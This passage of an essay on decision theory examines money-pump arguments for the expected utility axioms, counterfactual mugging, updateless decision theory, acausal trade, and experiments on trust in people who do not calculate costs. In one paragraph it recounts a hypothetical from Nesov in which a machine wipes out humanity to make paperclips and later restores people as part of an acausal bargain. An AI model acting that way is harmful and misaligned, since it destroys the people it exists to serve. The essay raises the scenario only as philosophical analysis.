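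The remaining possibility is to change the theory. On Tuesday the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Refusing everything is better than paying to cancel, so he would keep his 20 cents. This is a form of resolute choice, and it violates Decision-Tree Separability. If his wife makes Monday's decision, and they share a bank account and both use causal decision theory, it isn't clear whether her decision belongs to his plan. If it doesn't, she pays the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. If Tuesday's choice is the only one, planning doesn't help, and he still buys a box that loses money on average.

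Another repair lets the buyer consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. One set makes the first box look empty and another does the same for the second, so he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this rule makes him ambiguity-averse, and Elga and Gustafsson have a money pump for ambiguity-averse agents.

Or he could switch to evidential decision theory, which avoids the loss without giving up precise probabilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept exploitation arguments for maximising expected utility and then ignore an exploitation argument about how to calculate it. That seems right, at least for anyone who relies on such arguments, but a causal decision theorist who accepts expected utility theory for other reasons could still dismiss both kinds of argument.

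### Blackmailing the evidential decision theorist

Evidential decision theorists can also lose money to someone who reads their code. In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an artificial agent that has made a fortune on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code and can find out whether there is a scandal.

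Suppose the researcher sends a demand for $100 million only when exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay. The agent knows this rule. When the demand arrives, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing would be evidence that there is one. An evidential decision theorist would rather learn that it is losing $100 million than $150 million, so it pays.

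Paying does not prevent a scandal, so a causal decision theorist refuses. An agent that always pays receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and loses about $100 million on average. An agent that always refuses receives the demand only when there is a scandal and loses $600,000 on average, all from the scandal itself.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in the paper of that name, is meant to do well in all these cases. An agent who follows it treats its choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have modelled, and chooses the output that would have the best results wherever the procedure appears. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, buys neither of the seller's boxes and refuses the researcher's demand. But it is hard to say what would have happened if a fixed procedure had given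 a different output.

### New goals, new calculations or broken axioms?

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the causal, evidential and functional theories as competing ways to calculate the expected utility of a course of action. The four axioms don't settle which theory is right, because they constrain how an agent ranks prospects, not how it matches prospects to actions. In Newcomb's problem, supporters of all three theories agree that a 99% chance of a million dollars is better than a 1% chance, but they disagree about which action gives which chance.

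| Case | What others see or predict | What helps the agent | Does this violate an axiom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | Whether she will give in | A strong dislike of giving in | No |
| Frank's conscience | Honesty | Caring about guilt as well as money | No |
| Gauthier's cooperators | A disposition to cooperate | Keeping to the disposition | No, but the agent acts against its preferences |
| Program equilibrium | The code | Choosing a program, not an action | No |
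| Two boxes for sale | Which box he will buy | Another way of calculating expectations | No |
| Blackmail | Whether it will pay | Another way of calculating expectations | No |

Gauthier's cooperators come closest to abandoning expected utility theory, since their preferences satisfy the axioms but don't determine what they do. An observer who saw only their choices could describe them as people with a conscience.

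One exception to this pattern would be a case where an eccentric offers a prize for violating an axiom. A more interesting exception would be an ordinary game, with no such prize, in which violating an axiom gives an agent an advantage it could not get by changing its goals.

Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, found something close to this. He extended the model in an early version of Dekel and his co-authors' paper to players who may violate Independence. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. Because 10 is so large, two players who use the same strategy do best if each cooperates with a probability of two-thirds, which gives each an average of 3⅔. They can't take turns, because neither knows which side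 of the game they are on.

An expected utility maximiser randomises between two actions only if she is indifferent between them, and in that case she would be just as willing to cooperate every time. Newcomers who keep cooperating two-thirds of the time might therefore meet locals who always cooperate, and would then earn an average of 5⅓. So a population of expected utility maximisers can't be stable in this game.

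Von Widekind describes a population that newcomers can't take advantage of. When a partner cooperates with a probability of two-thirds, members of the population are indifferent between all probabilities of cooperating from zero to two-thirds, and they like any higher probability less. With any other partner, they defect. These preferences violate Independence. A member facing a partner of the first kind prefers defecting to cooperating, so by Independence it should prefer defecting to any gamble between the two. Yet it is indifferent between defecting and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of cooperating.

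The example works only if players can observe each other's preferences in fine detail. It also doesn't show that expected utility maximisers would die out, because a population with no stable outcome may keep changing. And it doesn't support every rival theory. Von Widekind points out that some cautious players who follow Quiggin's rank-dependent utility theory would refuse to randomise at all, so his own results don't cover them.

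A defender of the axioms could redescribe the outcomes to include the probability of cooperating, but the player would then care about a probability as well as what actually happened. Gustafsson could also say that preferences aren't rational merely because they spread. But the example counts against the prediction that selection always favours expected utility maximisers, because once von Widekind's population is established, a small group of maximisers can't enter it and do better.

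## What if society rewards some ways of deciding and punishes others?

In von Widekind's games, players earn more or less depending on preferences that others can see. Real people also choose friends, partners and leaders partly by how they seem to make decisions. Someone who always agrees to do favours may still lose friends if she first works out what she would have to give up for each one.

The predictive version of the money-pump argument assumes that an agent can adopt whatever way of deciding avoids losses in trade without losing friends, standing or office. But colleagues' goodwill might be worth more to the candidate than the dean's fees. Evidence about whom people trust can show whether such goodwill exists and what earns it.

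### The envelope game

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models a partner who cares how you decide. In each round, the first player receives an envelope with the amount she would gain by cheating written inside. She chooses whether to look, and then whether to cooperate or cheat. The second player sees both choices and then continues or ends the relationship.

Suppose Ines minds a neighbour's shop once a week. An honest week is worth 1 to her and 1 to him. If she empties the till, she gets 2 in an ordinary week, but 30 in the one week out of five when the till is full. The theft costs him 10 either way. She can count the till to find out which kind of week it is, but he will know that she did. As long as he is satisfied, the arrangement has a 90% chance of continuing for another week, so it lasts ten weeks on average.

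If Ines counted the till and stole only when it was full, the neighbour would gain 1 in four weeks out of five and lose 10 in the other. He would lose 1.2 a week on average, so he would be better off without her. He may therefore end the arrangement if he learns that she has counted the till, even if nothing is missing. The table shows how much Ines can expect to earn in total.

| What Ines does | He leaves if she counts or steals | He leaves only if she steals |
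|---|---|---|
| Never counts, never steals | 10 | 10 |
| Counts, never steals | 1 | 10 |
| Counts, steals only when the till is full | 6.8 | 24.3 |
| Always steals | 7.6 | 7.6 |

If he tolerates counting, she does best by stealing only when the till is full, but otherwise she does best by never counting or stealing.

In general, let a be the first player's gain from an honest round, w the chance of another round, and p the chance that the temptation is low. Let c₁ be what she gets by cheating when the temptation is low, and c₂ what she gets when it is high. Cooperating without looking is a Nash equilibrium if

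a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂.

For Ines, the left side is 10 and the right side is 7.6. Cooperating after looking is harder to sustain, because a player who has seen a high temptation can act on it. It requires a / (1 − w) to be at least c₂. Ines would not meet this condition, since her a / (1 − w) is 10 and her c₂ is 30.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that even if Ines never counts, the neighbour does better by watching for it, as long as there is any chance, however small, that she will. But the model doesn't guarantee trust. It always has another equilibrium, in which the first player cheats and the second leaves no matter what she does. In simulations where successful strategies spread, some populations ended up in that equilibrium.

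Ines passes up information she could get without paying. An expected utility maximiser usually has no reason to do that, because she could ignore what she learned. But Ines would lose her job if she counted the till, so she maximises expected utility by not counting it. Her preferences can satisfy all four axioms, though she can't decide in the most obvious way, which is to find out how good each option is and take the best one.

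If she could count the till secretly, she would do better to count it and wait. Hoffman and colleagues assume that people can't hide that they've looked, because hesitation, blushing and the questions they ask give them away. They consider this more realistic than Frank's account of love, which they read as requiring that a person's feelings now make it impossible to leave later. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) applies the same idea to partners who meet only once.

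### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, people chose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. The second measured how long people considered the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they had decided. People who cooperated without calculating earned more trust from observers than those who calculated first, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

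Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with 1,306 pairs of people. The first person in each pair read about a victim who had entrusted 10p to a cheat and got nothing back. She had 10p of her own and could help the victim at a cost of between 0p and 10p. Before deciding, she could check the exact cost, which was always 5p. The second person then chose how much of another 10p to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that sum, and she decided how much to return. In half the pairs, the second person could take into account whether she had checked the cost.

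Helpers who hadn't checked the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that others trusted them more was mixed. That weakens the case for social pressure, because not calculating benefits a helper only if others respond to it. The stakes were also only pennies. When people could pay to punish the cheat instead, Engeler and Raihani found no evidence that punishers who hadn't checked the cost were more trustworthy than those who had.

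### Refusing to kill one person to save five

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) studied a different kind of calculation. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. One person thinks the stranger should be pushed because it is better to save five lives than one. Another says killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences.

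In a version with real money, 144 participants each played a trust game with one of these two people. Those who played with the one who refused to kill handed over 59% of their money, compared with 40% for the other. Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves trusted the two about equally, so the gap wasn't simply due to people trusting those who agree with them.

The replication database entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, from FORRT, lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) challenges how general the pattern is, and Everett and colleagues had themselves found that it depends on the dilemma. The table shows how much of their money participants handed over in four of the studies.

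| Dilemma | To the person who refuses | To the person who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger off the footbridge | 59% | 40% |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | 67% | 56% |
| Divert the trolley towards a single worker | 53% | 59% |
| Stab a trapped soldier before the enemy can torture him to death | 51% | 64% |

The difference in the third row could be due to chance. Everett and colleagues suggest that participants distrust people who would use someone as a mere means. The stranger's body stops the trolley, whereas the single worker just happens to be in its way. The soldier begs his commander not to leave him to the torturers. Someone who insists that killing is always wrong would leave him there despite his plea. Participants entrusted less money to this person, despite rating them as more moral. But the person willing to stab the soldier said it would reduce his suffering, a reason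 a calculating person might also give.

### The ruler who loses office

One of Salamon's examples of losing control is a ruler ousted for unpopular policies. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, studied how people judge leaders facing hard choices. Nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries took part in late 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some, for example, read about a leader who would give scarce ventilators to younger patients first, or one who would give everyone equal access.

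Across three dilemmas of this kind, leaders willing to sacrifice some people's interests for the greater good scored 3.35 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.95 for those who refused. Participants also voted for a leader to control a charitable donation, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. The researchers estimated that a voter had a 21% chance of choosing the leader willing to make the sacrifice, after adjusting for the voter's background and own view of the policy. The ratings are more reliable than the votes, because the researchers excluded almost half of the participants for misunderstanding the voting task.

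People didn't object to calculation itself. Leaders who would send medicine or protective equipment wherever it would do the most good scored 4.51, compared with 3.98 for those who would put their own citizens first.

Suppose a ruler cares only about saving lives. One policy for rationing treatment would save 1,000 people but give her only a 20% chance of re-election. A more popular policy would save 900 and give her an 80% chance. If she wins, she can save another 500 people whom her opponent would not. The first policy saves 1,100 people on average and the second saves 1,300, so she should choose the second. An adviser who looked only at the direct results would wrongly recommend the first, but the ruler still maximises expected utility by choosing the second.

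Public opinion can even push a ruler through a cycle of policy changes. In the devoted democrat's country, majorities prefer policy A to B, B to C and C to A. The government starts with A, and each change of policy costs $1 million. If voters remove any ruler who resists a change the majority wants, a ruler who wants to stay in office will switch to C, then B, then back to A, leaving the country $3 million poorer.

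The ruler prefers being in office to being out of it, whatever the policy, and she could not have kept both policy A and her job for free. So her preferences are not circular, though they might seem so to someone who saw only the policies. The public, however, paid for policy A when it could have kept it for free.

### Adopting your friends' ethics

Salamon also mentions that an agent might gain resources by making friends and adopting the ethics they would like it to have. Friends often want more than good behaviour. Hoffman and colleagues describe experiments in which receiving a gift made people more cooperative towards the giver if the giver was a stranger, but not if the giver was a friend. Other research found that people take offence when a close friend repays a kindness immediately. A friend who keeps track of favours may seem likely to leave when the favours are no longer even.

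Suppose a newcomer to a village stops keeping track of favours. She loses $200 a year because some people never repay her, but her neighbours give her help worth $1,000. She comes out ahead even by her old standards, provided her neighbours would notice if she secretly kept track. She has let some people take advantage of her, but her preferences need not be circular or incomplete. She may have come to care about her neighbours, much as Bostrom's machine might come to value honesty for the sake of its steel supply.

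Making friends is not always worth adopting their ethics. If she had moved to the village to protect whales and her new neighbours hunted them for a living, doing so would help her make friends but defeat her purpose in coming.

### Pressure to be consistent

Groups also punish people for changing their minds. During the 2004 American presidential campaign, a Republican advertisement mocked John Kerry by showing him windsurfing first one way and then the other. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a politician who starts to support gay marriage once it is popular. Gay rights activists have reason to fear he will drop the cause if it becomes unpopular again. Women's rights activists should distrust him too, even if he has always supported them, because he might abandon them if their cause became unpopular.

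This pressure favours keeping the same positions over time, which the axioms don't require. The politician could satisfy all four axioms before and after he changes his mind, while a colleague who never changes her mind could have circular preferences about three tax plans.

Still, a reputation for steadiness can protect such a person from money pumps. If the dean's candidate has told everyone that they are keeping contract A, they may be too embarrassed to start trading. Reputation also gives a resolute chooser a reason to keep to her plan when a better offer arrives, which the game-show contestant lacked. If other people will trust her less for abandoning the plan, that loss may outweigh what she would gain from the offer.

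### Rules that restrain exploiters

Society can also protect inconsistent people by making exploitation unprofitable. Suppose the dean earns $10 from each honest deal with the candidate, and there is always a 90% chance of another. The relationship is worth $100 to him. If one round of swaps would earn him $60 but end the relationship, he does better by not exploiting the candidate's circular preferences. A stranger about to leave town expects no future deals, so he has no such reason to hold back.

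Laws against fraud may not stop the stranger, because the candidate knowingly agrees to every swap. The dean also has the excuse that he only offered what the candidate wanted. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, show how strict rules can help when excuses are hard to check. In their example, two roommates share the cleaning. If each can skip a turn when ill or overworked, a lazy roommate can pretend to be busy, an excuse that a fixed rota removes.

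In the model, people differ in patience, meaning how much they value a future benefit compared with the same benefit now. Suppose cleaning is a loss of 0.5, being trusted next time is a gain of 2, and a false excuse works 40% of the time. Under the flexible arrangement, someone who skips a turn has only a 60% chance of losing that future trust, so cleaning is worthwhile only for people who value future benefits at 42% or more of present ones. The strict rule lowers that threshold to 25%, which makes some opportunists do their share.

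But the strict rule also makes some people clean when they are ill. In one of the model's settings, they lose 2 by doing so and produce a benefit of only 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among friends and family, and strict ones among strangers or where trust is low.

A university could similarly allow only one change of contract a year. That would stop the dean's scheme without making him admit his motives, but it would also prevent some exchanges that both sides wanted. Where such rules work, people with circular preferences lose less, so they have less reason to change those preferences.

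### Does anyone reward breaking an axiom?

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Kahneman asked Molly Crockett, one of the researchers behind the footbridge studies, whether people like those who follow moral rules or those who are trustworthy. She replied that we can't see inside someone's head, so we use their judgements to work out what they value. On this view, observers look for particular goals, and an expected utility maximiser can have those goals.

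The person who refuses to push the stranger may give great weight to not using people as means, in which case they satisfy the axioms. If they would also refuse even the tiniest risk of using someone as a means, however many lives were at stake, they violate Continuity. The participants couldn't tell which kind of person they were dealing with, so their trust can't have been a reward for violating Continuity. The soldier's case also suggests that people don't always reward inflexibility.

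Sacred values are a harder case. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn someone for even considering certain trade-offs, such as selling a child, and condemn them more the longer they deliberate, even if they then refuse. But a mother who won't consider a price needn't have incomplete preferences. If a preference is a disposition to rank things when you compare them, as Gustafsson thinks, she may have a complete ranking that she never consults. She might also value her child far above any sum that anyone could offer. Most parents act as though some benefits justify some risk to a child. They drive their children to the shops, for example, and their neighbours don't shun them for it.

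Fairness might provide a better example. Patients might trust a doctor who tosses a coin for the last kidney more than one who picks a recipient. But a doctor who cared only about saving lives and keeping her patients' trust would also toss the coin, and her preferences could satisfy Independence. To favour a doctor who violates the axiom over this one, patients would have to see what each would do if nobody were watching. In the trust experiments, people saw only what others chose, what reasons they gave, and how they decided.

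## What if the agent's choice is linked to agents and possibilities it cannot affect?

A doctor who tosses a coin to decide who gets the last kidney may earn her patients' trust because they see her do it. She can weigh that trust like any other effect of her choice. But a choice can be linked to things it has no effect on. If a coin had landed the other way, a predictor might have paid you because of what it expected you to do now. Someone on a distant planet may be reaching the same decision as you by the same reasoning.

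The money-pump argument assumes that an agent can ignore links between its choice and the agents or possibilities it cannot affect. Once the wheel has stopped on green, the game-show contestant is supposed to disregard the 89% chance of nothing, and the dean's candidate never has to consider what other candidates are deciding. Updatelessness and acausal trade challenge this assumption. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before its observations, so it still gives weight to possibilities those observations have ruled out. In acausal trade, agents who cannot affect or contact each other cooperate, each acting on a prediction of how the other decides.

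### The counterfactual mugging

The usual test case for updatelessness comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

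| Policy | After tails | After heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, anyone who wants money would choose to be a payer, and might even sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. But Nesov stipulates that you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, and that you will never meet the predictor again. The coin is also deterministic, so there is no parallel branch of the universe in which another you collects the $10,000.

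An agent that looks only forward refuses to pay, because paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, but here the agent has already seen tails, so paying is evidence only that it will be $100 poorer.

Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. If it is right with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a).

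An updateless agent pays. It considers every policy, meaning every complete rule for what to do after each possible observation, and chooses the one with the highest value of

the sum, over all possible worlds w, of P(w) × u(what the policy leads to in w),

where P(w) is the probability it gave w before observing anything. It doesn't ignore what it sees. Its policy can be to carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home otherwise. But it chooses the whole policy using the earlier probabilities. This resembles resolute choice, except that the agent need never have made a plan. It does what it would have planned to do if it had thought about the matter in time.

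### Is the game already over?

The simplest objection is that the agent cannot get the money. A commenter on Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) illustrated this with two programming tasks. In the first, you write a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the second, printing 1 gives you an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100. The right answer is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, and the commenter saw no reason why one program should be right for both.

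Nesov replied that any rule you could adopt after seeing the coin is one you could have adopted beforehand, as an instruction for what to do after tails. On this view, you have been following some such rule all along, and the predictor examined that rule. This explains why people who pay do better on average, but not why someone who has seen tails should care about the average.

One variation seems to help the updateless side, but it counts against causal decision theory more than against updating. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid after the other result. An agent that pays after either result ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands. A causal decision theorist refuses after either result and gets nothing. But an evidential decision theorist sees that paying after heads is good evidence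 that it would have paid after tails, so it pays too, without giving any weight to a possibility it has ruled out. The variation is also not a money pump, since the causal theorist misses a gain but doesn't pay anything.

Another difficulty is deciding which ruled-out possibilities to count. Commenters under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If q is the chance of meeting the rival instead of the first predictor, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − q) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%.

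One commenter answered that the first predictor has turned up and the rival hasn't. But this dismisses the rival because of an observation, and the agent isn't supposed to dismiss heads because it observed tails. A better answer is that the rival is no likelier than a third predictor who pays people for not refusing, so the two roughly cancel out. Even so, the right choice depends on the agent's initial probabilities, which may be hard to determine.

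### Might you be the prediction?

A causal decision theorist may have another reason to pay. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) starts from the idea that a predictor might work by simulating you. If you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person, your choice may cause the prediction. Suppose you face Newcomb's problem and think the two are equally likely. Taking one box then has an even chance of putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box and an even chance of costing you $1,000, so on average it is worth $499,500 more than taking both.

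The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose the predictor simulates you once, and only if the coin lands heads, to see what you would do if told it had landed tails. When you hear that it landed tails, there is an even chance that you are in the simulation. If you are, paying earns the real you $10,000. Otherwise, it costs you $100. If you care how much money the real you has, paying is worth $4,950 on average, the same figure the updateless agent calculated. But you reach it using all your evidence and considering only what your choice can bring about, because you aren't sure which branch you are in.

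This would let a defender of money pumps keep Decision-Tree Separability, the premise that only what the agent can still reach matters. But it doesn't work in every case, because Cooper and colleagues need the prediction to vary smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each option. They describe cases with sudden jumps in which no reasonable view about where you might be always fits the policy that was best in advance. Suspecting that you are a simulation is also less natural if the predictor judged you by your face. They suggest that perhaps you should identify with the prediction anyway, because it acts just as you do.

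### Trading without contact

Suppose a forester and a builder live on planets so far apart that no signal can pass between them. The forester wants as many forests as possible, wherever they are, and the builder wants as many lighthouses as possible, wherever they are. The forester's planet is rocky, so the forester could plant 10 forests or build 30 lighthouses. The builder's planet is fertile, so the builder could build 10 lighthouses or plant 30 forests.

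| | Builder builds lighthouses | Builder plants forests |
|---|---|---|
| Forester plants forests | 10 forests, 10 lighthouses | 40 forests, no lighthouses |
| Forester builds lighthouses | No forests, 40 lighthouses | 30 forests, 30 lighthouses |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the builder does, the forester gets 10 more forests by planting them itself, but both do better if each serves the other's goal. They could cooperate as follows.

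1. The forester works out that a builder probably exists, what it wants and what its land is good for.
2. It models how the builder decides. It finds that the builder will plant forests if it predicts that the forester will build lighthouses, and not otherwise.
3. The builder models the forester and finds the same.
4. The forester therefore expects 30 forests if it builds lighthouses and only 10 if it doesn't, so it builds lighthouses. The builder plants forests for the same reason.

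Neither agent sends a message or ever sees what it got in return. Programs that cooperate after finding a proof of each other's cooperation show that two predictions can both be correct even when each depends on the other.

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 for a kind of cooperation that relies less on modelling particular partners. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) introduces the idea with a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents that have identical source code. Neither can affect the other, but each agent's choice is strong evidence of what the other will choose, so both should cooperate according to evidential and functional decision theory. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason about such problems much as we do but want different things. Oesterheld proposes that we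 give some weight to their goals, because doing so is evidence that they give some weight to ours.

Suppose the builder plants forests with probability a if the forester cooperates, and with probability b if it doesn't. Cooperating gets the forester 30a forests on average, and not cooperating gets it 10 + 30b. So the evidence is strong enough to favour cooperating only if a − b is more than 1/3. That is a strong correlation to expect between two strangers, but a much weaker one is enough if there are many builders. If 1,000 builders all want lighthouses, the forester's 30 lighthouses benefit every one of them. If each builder is just one percentage point more likely to plant 30 forests when the forester cooperates, the forester can expect 300 more forests in exchange for the 10 it gives up.

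A causal decision theorist rejects the calculation, thinking a and b should be equal because the forester can't affect the builders. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) aims for the cooperation that functional decision theory recommends, but without asking what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output. Its agent treats its own action as evidence in an ordinary predictive model. If similar agents tend to act alike, the model will learn this.

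Even someone who accepts the evidential reasoning may doubt that it has much practical use. For the reasoning to apply, the forester has to care about forests it will never see and know roughly what the builders value, though it has never met one. My decision to help distant strangers may be evidence about people brought up on the same arguments, but only very weak evidence about minds that evolved elsewhere. The parties also have to settle on the same division of effort without discussing it, when many divisions would leave everyone better off. Dai asked in the 2009 thread whether the rule for dividing things would have to be so obviously fair that everyone would pick it unprompted.

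### Trade between possible worlds

None of this requires the forester to violate an axiom. The forests on the builder's planet are real, so they belong in the description of the final outcome, and the forester is maximising their expected number. As with the boxes for sale, the dispute is about how to calculate the expectation.

In Nesov's version of acausal trade, a coin toss decides which of the two agents will ever exist, and the forester is the one that does. It knows there is no builder. But if the forester would build lighthouses when it exists, and the builder would plant forests when it exists, then the expected value before the toss is 15 units for each goal instead of 5. An updateless forester may therefore build 30 lighthouses for a builder that never existed.

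Nesov applied this to artificial minds. A machine that had wiped out humanity to make paperclips might notice that people could easily have built a kinder machine instead. It might then restore humanity from surviving records, as its side of a bargain in which the kinder machine would have made some paperclips. Another commenter was suspicious of this, because human values are a tiny fraction of the possible sets of preferences. Nesov answered that the kinder machine's share would depend on how likely people had been to build it, and that a shared history would make it easier to work out what that machine wanted. A third commenter rejected the idea, saying that if your possible futures seem to interact, you have described them wrongly.

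If there is a distant builder, the forester can cooperate while considering only what is actual. Cooperating when there is no such builder requires the forester to consider possibilities that aren't actual, so only that kind of trade conflicts with Separability.

### Wei Dai's three buttons

Dai's post began with a different problem, indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world. Independence seems reasonable when you are uncertain only about what the world is like. If only one possible world is actual, what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect what you want in this one. With indexical uncertainty, though, all the places you might be are real, and what happens in one can matter to what you want in another.

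In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep. You and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Suppose exactly one of two vaccines works, each is equally likely to be the effective one, and you want at least one of you to be immune. Since you and the copy think alike, you will both press the same button.

| Button | What it does | Chance that at least one of you is immune |
|---|---|---|
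| A | Gives vaccine A | 50% |
| B | Gives vaccine B | 50% |
| C | Gives vaccine A to the original and B to the copy | 100% |

You should obviously press C. But from your perspective, C gives a 50% chance each of vaccine A and vaccine B. If A and B are equally good, Independence implies that this gamble is no better than getting either one for certain.

The trouble comes from treating "I get vaccine A" as a final outcome, when its value depends on what the copy gets. If the outcomes describe both of you, button C leads to a better one, and your preferences satisfy Independence. Dai anticipated this answer and pointed out a drawback, which is that the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. So the example shows that you can't always work out expected utility one location at a time, but it gives no reason to rank whole-world outcomes in a way that violates Independence.

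Nesov replied to Dai that the same problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can trade with each other. In a comment under *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalls drawing on that discussion to write up updateless decision theory two months later. The theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until someone found the right approach. Dai believes the problem is still open.

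### Garrabrant's claim

*On The Independence Axiom* also quotes a December 2022 forum comment by Garrabrant, who proposed the couple's way of choosing a city. He called expected utility maximisation a mistake. As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds in which you would have observed something else. He thought the discovery of updatelessness should have made people reconsider utility theory, and that they had failed to notice this.

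The claim fits the arguments for Independence well. The host's scheme relies on this assumption, and Elga and Gustafsson's Learning Elimination states it explicitly. The claim doesn't fit the pump against circular preferences, in which the candidate knows everything from the start and observes nothing about the world along the way. But a full defence of expected utility theory has to include Independence, so Garrabrant is right that the whole argument relies on the assumption somewhere.

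Someone who pays the mugger need not violate Independence. She prefers keeping $100 to losing it, yet prefers a policy on which she loses it after tails. This would violate the axiom only if the two policies led to the same outcome after heads, but the paying policy leads to $10,000 and the other leads to nothing. A person whose utility is her wealth satisfies all four axioms and would choose the paying policy.

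### Choosing a whole policy at once

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, Benja Fallenstein (2012) had already described an agent that chooses this way. Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that can write down what it would do in every conceivable situation. It makes a single choice between enormous tables of instructions, and if its ranking of the resulting prospects satisfies the axioms, it picks the table with the highest expected utility. Others have since made the same point in reply to Garrabrant. They argue that an updateless agent does maximise expected utility, and only appears not to if you examine its actions one at a time.

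*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this reasoner stands outside time, whereas real agents make one decision after another and shouldn't have to imitate it. This objection is odd because the essay also relies on updateless agents, which do choose as if from outside time.

A better answer is that choosing a whole policy doesn't by itself require Independence. Garrabrant's couple can also choose once between complete policies, and they lose nothing by violating the axiom because there is no second choice for the first to conflict with. The whole-policy reply shows that an updateless agent can maximise expected utility without showing that it must.

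Fallenstein has a separate argument for that. Suppose you can bet on a coin, winning $10,000 if you correctly call heads but only $100 if you correctly call tails. There is a 3% chance that the organiser will cancel the game. If the game goes ahead, heads is the better bet, and if it doesn't, your bet makes no difference. So you should bet on heads. The conclusion is hard to deny, but the argument judges the bet by what you would want if you knew whether the game was going ahead, and Garrabrant questions that step.

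She also challenges anyone who, like the couple, prefers a lottery to each of its prizes. A parent with one old car and two children might want to toss a coin for it. She asks whether the parent would be just as happy to let the children's eccentric former kindergarten teacher say which of them had behaved better, if either answer seemed equally likely. If not, the parent wants a particular kind of procedure rather than a 50% chance for each child, and can include that procedure in the outcome. This challenge works well against someone who is vague about what they value, but less well against a couple who would accept any procedure that gave each of them the same chance.

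Outcomes can even include what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) consider a judge deciding whether to release people before trial or demand cash bail. Suppose that, out of every 42 people, bail would prevent 6 new arrests but cause 5 that release would have avoided. A judge who minds causing an arrest twice as much as failing to prevent one will release them, though this leads to one more arrest overall. Critics had warned that such preferences violate the axioms and invite money pumps. Koch and colleagues prove that these preferences satisfy the axioms if each outcome lists what would have happened under every available decision. They can still violate the axioms if outcomes include only what actually happened.

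The judge and the updateless agent both take account of things that didn't happen. The judge cares about them as facts about the defendant, whereas the updateless agent may care only about money, including money she would have had if the coin had landed heads.

### What is left of the pump?

A commenter under *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* pointed out that updatelessness is inconsistent with Separability, a premise on which Gustafsson's money pumps depend. Independence may still hold for an updateless agent, but these pumps can't be used to defend it.

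| | Looks only at what is still possible | Follows the policy that looked best in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies Independence | Refuses the mugger, and nobody can pump it | Pays the mugger, and nobody can pump it |
| Violates Independence | Pays the host a dollar | Keeps the dollar and turns down the host's cash |

Only the agent in the bottom left corner pays for something it could have kept. It could avoid the loss by moving up or by moving right, and the money pump doesn't determine which it should do.

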